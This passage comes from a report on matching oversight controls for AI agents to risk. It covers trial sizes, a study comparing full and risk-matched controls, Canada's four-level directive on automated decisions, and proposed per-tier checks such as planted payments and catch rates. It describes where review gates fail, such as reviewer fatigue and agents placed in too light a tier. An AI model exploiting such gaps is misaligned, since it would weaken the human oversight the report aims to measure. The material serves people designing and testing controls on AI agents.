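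Someone who doesn't know which group an agent is in would then judge the harm, including how much money was lost and whether the damage was reversible. The company would also count finished work, legitimate actions that the controls delayed, and minutes spent on review. At the end, independent assessors would rescore every agent to measure how much of the harm came from agents in the wrong tier.

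A trial comparing tiered controls with uniform ones would need many runs. If 1% of runs cause serious harm under uniform controls and tiering halves that rate, the trial needs about 4,700 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the starting rate is 0.1%, it needs about 47,000 in each group. Runs by the same agent tend to fail together, so the required numbers would be higher in practice, and a single company probably couldn't run the trial.

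Planted actions make a smaller trial possible. Reid and colleagues recommend testing overseers under their normal workload, using invented cases with known answers and past cases that experts have judged with plenty of time, and counting how many they catch. The workload has to be realistic because, as Turan argues, a gate's requests wear down its reviewer. A trial with fresh reviewers would make uniform controls look better than they are. Planted actions measure only how often reviewers catch problems, so the harm avoided still has to be estimated from that rate.

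Pan and Hou come closest to running the missing study. They compared full controls on every task with controls matched to each task's risk, using 537 tasks from a business platform that manages chains of shops and similar sites. In the matched version, simple queries got the lightest controls. Tasks that change data also went to a reviewing model, and the riskiest had their results checked and repaired afterwards.

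| | Full controls on every task | Controls matched to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| High-risk operations that ran without review | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Average time | 42.1 seconds | 22.4 seconds |
| Average model cost | $0.098 | $0.041 |

Pan and Hou attribute the higher success rate to fewer timeouts and fewer needless interruptions. The savings in time and money are large enough to take seriously. The result on safety is much weaker, because an operation can be harmful or harmless whether or not anyone reviewed it. The interval around the 0.5% figure also runs from 0.1% to 1.2%, so the study can't show which approach let less through. Pan and Hou tested their own product, sorted tasks rather than whole agents, and didn't measure reviewers' time.

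Their figures also show where tiering is likely to fail. About 3.4% of tasks started in the wrong tier, and the lightest tier had the highest rate of unreviewed high-risk operations, at 1.2%, compared with none in the heaviest.

Researchers can study misclassification with far fewer cases. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) tested whether reviewers gave low-, medium- and high-risk software changes the right risk label or one that was too low. Across 45 reviews, reviewers given materials based on a project's written governance rules were 2.4 times as likely to choose the right label as those given ordinary materials (interval 1.76 to 3.79). The ordinary group was therefore right in at most about 42% of cases, since the other group could not exceed 100%. A company could run the same kind of test on its own assessors in an afternoon.

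### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has matched controls to risk since 2019, longer than any of the schemes for AI agents. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make, or help officials make, decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests. Each system's score on a questionnaire places it at one of four levels.

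| Level | Expected impact | Expert review | Who decides | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
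| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

These duties come from the 2023 text. In its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned a further revision for 2025, and *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. Most of the systems are not agents, though *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the directive may extend to an agent that delegates tasks or carries out transactions.

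The expert review is less strict than third-party validation, because the reviewer can come from another government body, or the department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The top two levels also rely heavily on a person making the final decision, and the experiments on approving agents' actions give reason to doubt how much protection this provides.

Some evidence on compliance comes from *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, in which Bitar, Hall and Deshaies list peer review, contingency planning and the timing of published assessments among the directive's challenges. The Canadian government responded in 2023 by requiring departments to publish the assessment and the reviewers' findings before launching a system. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, people consulted for the review asked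 for further changes, including a public register of systems, stronger oversight and better assessments. The government has since created a register, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines what it omits.

Misclassification is harder to judge because no published audit appears to have had outsiders rescore a sample of systems. The government wrote a guide to make answers to the questionnaire more consistent, and Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that the questionnaire's designers have repeatedly updated its criteria. These updates suggest that the designers saw room for improvement, but they don't show how often systems are misclassified.

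The evidence on outcomes is the weakest. People consulted for the third review asked the government to examine whether the existing requirements work, and no published comparison appears to show that they have reduced wrong or harmful decisions. One audit measured results, but for an agency that the directive doesn't cover. Castanet's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* reports that Canada's auditor general found the tax agency's chatbot gave correct information about a third of the time. The agency's human staff gave accurate answers to fewer than one in five callers about personal income tax. The questions may not have been comparable, but the audit is still a useful model because it checked the answers people received from both the staff and the software.

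Canada has run its tiered scheme for seven years and kept correcting it, which shows that a large organisation can do this but not that the tiers made anyone safer.

### Measures for each tier

A deployer can't wait for a large trial, but it can collect a few numbers to check whether the scheme is failing. The frequencies and limits below are suggestions for the invoice company.

| Measure | Low tier | Medium tier | High tier |
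|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification found on review | Rescore a random tenth of agents each year | Rescore every agent each year | A second assessor rescores every agent twice a year |
| Planted-action catch rate | Check that an attempt to use an unapproved tool raises an alert | 20 planted payments a quarter | 50 planted payments a quarter, for clerks and monitors separately |
| Time to stop | The owner revokes access within a day | A clerk freezes prepared payments before the next release | No more than five minutes from the first wrong payment to the last |
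| Audit findings closed | Within six months | Within three months | Serious ones before the agent runs again |

The company should count agents whose tier was too low separately from those whose tier was too high, because only the first group is missing protection. If reviewers check a random tenth of the low-tier agents and find that 5 of 30 belong higher, the sample is too small and they should rescore every low-tier agent. An audit finding should count as closed only after someone has repeated the failed test.

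Catch rates are easy to misread because they depend on how hard the mistakes are to find and fix. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed between 8% and 75% of defects depending on the task, so a company could improve its score by planting easier mistakes. It should keep the same mix of easy and hard cases each quarter. Skilled programmers did better in that study, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference, which suggests having someone who knows the accounts review the payments.

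Reid and colleagues add a limit on how many reviews each person can handle at each tier. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. A falling catch rate among the clerks who handle the most payments would be a good reason to lower that limit.
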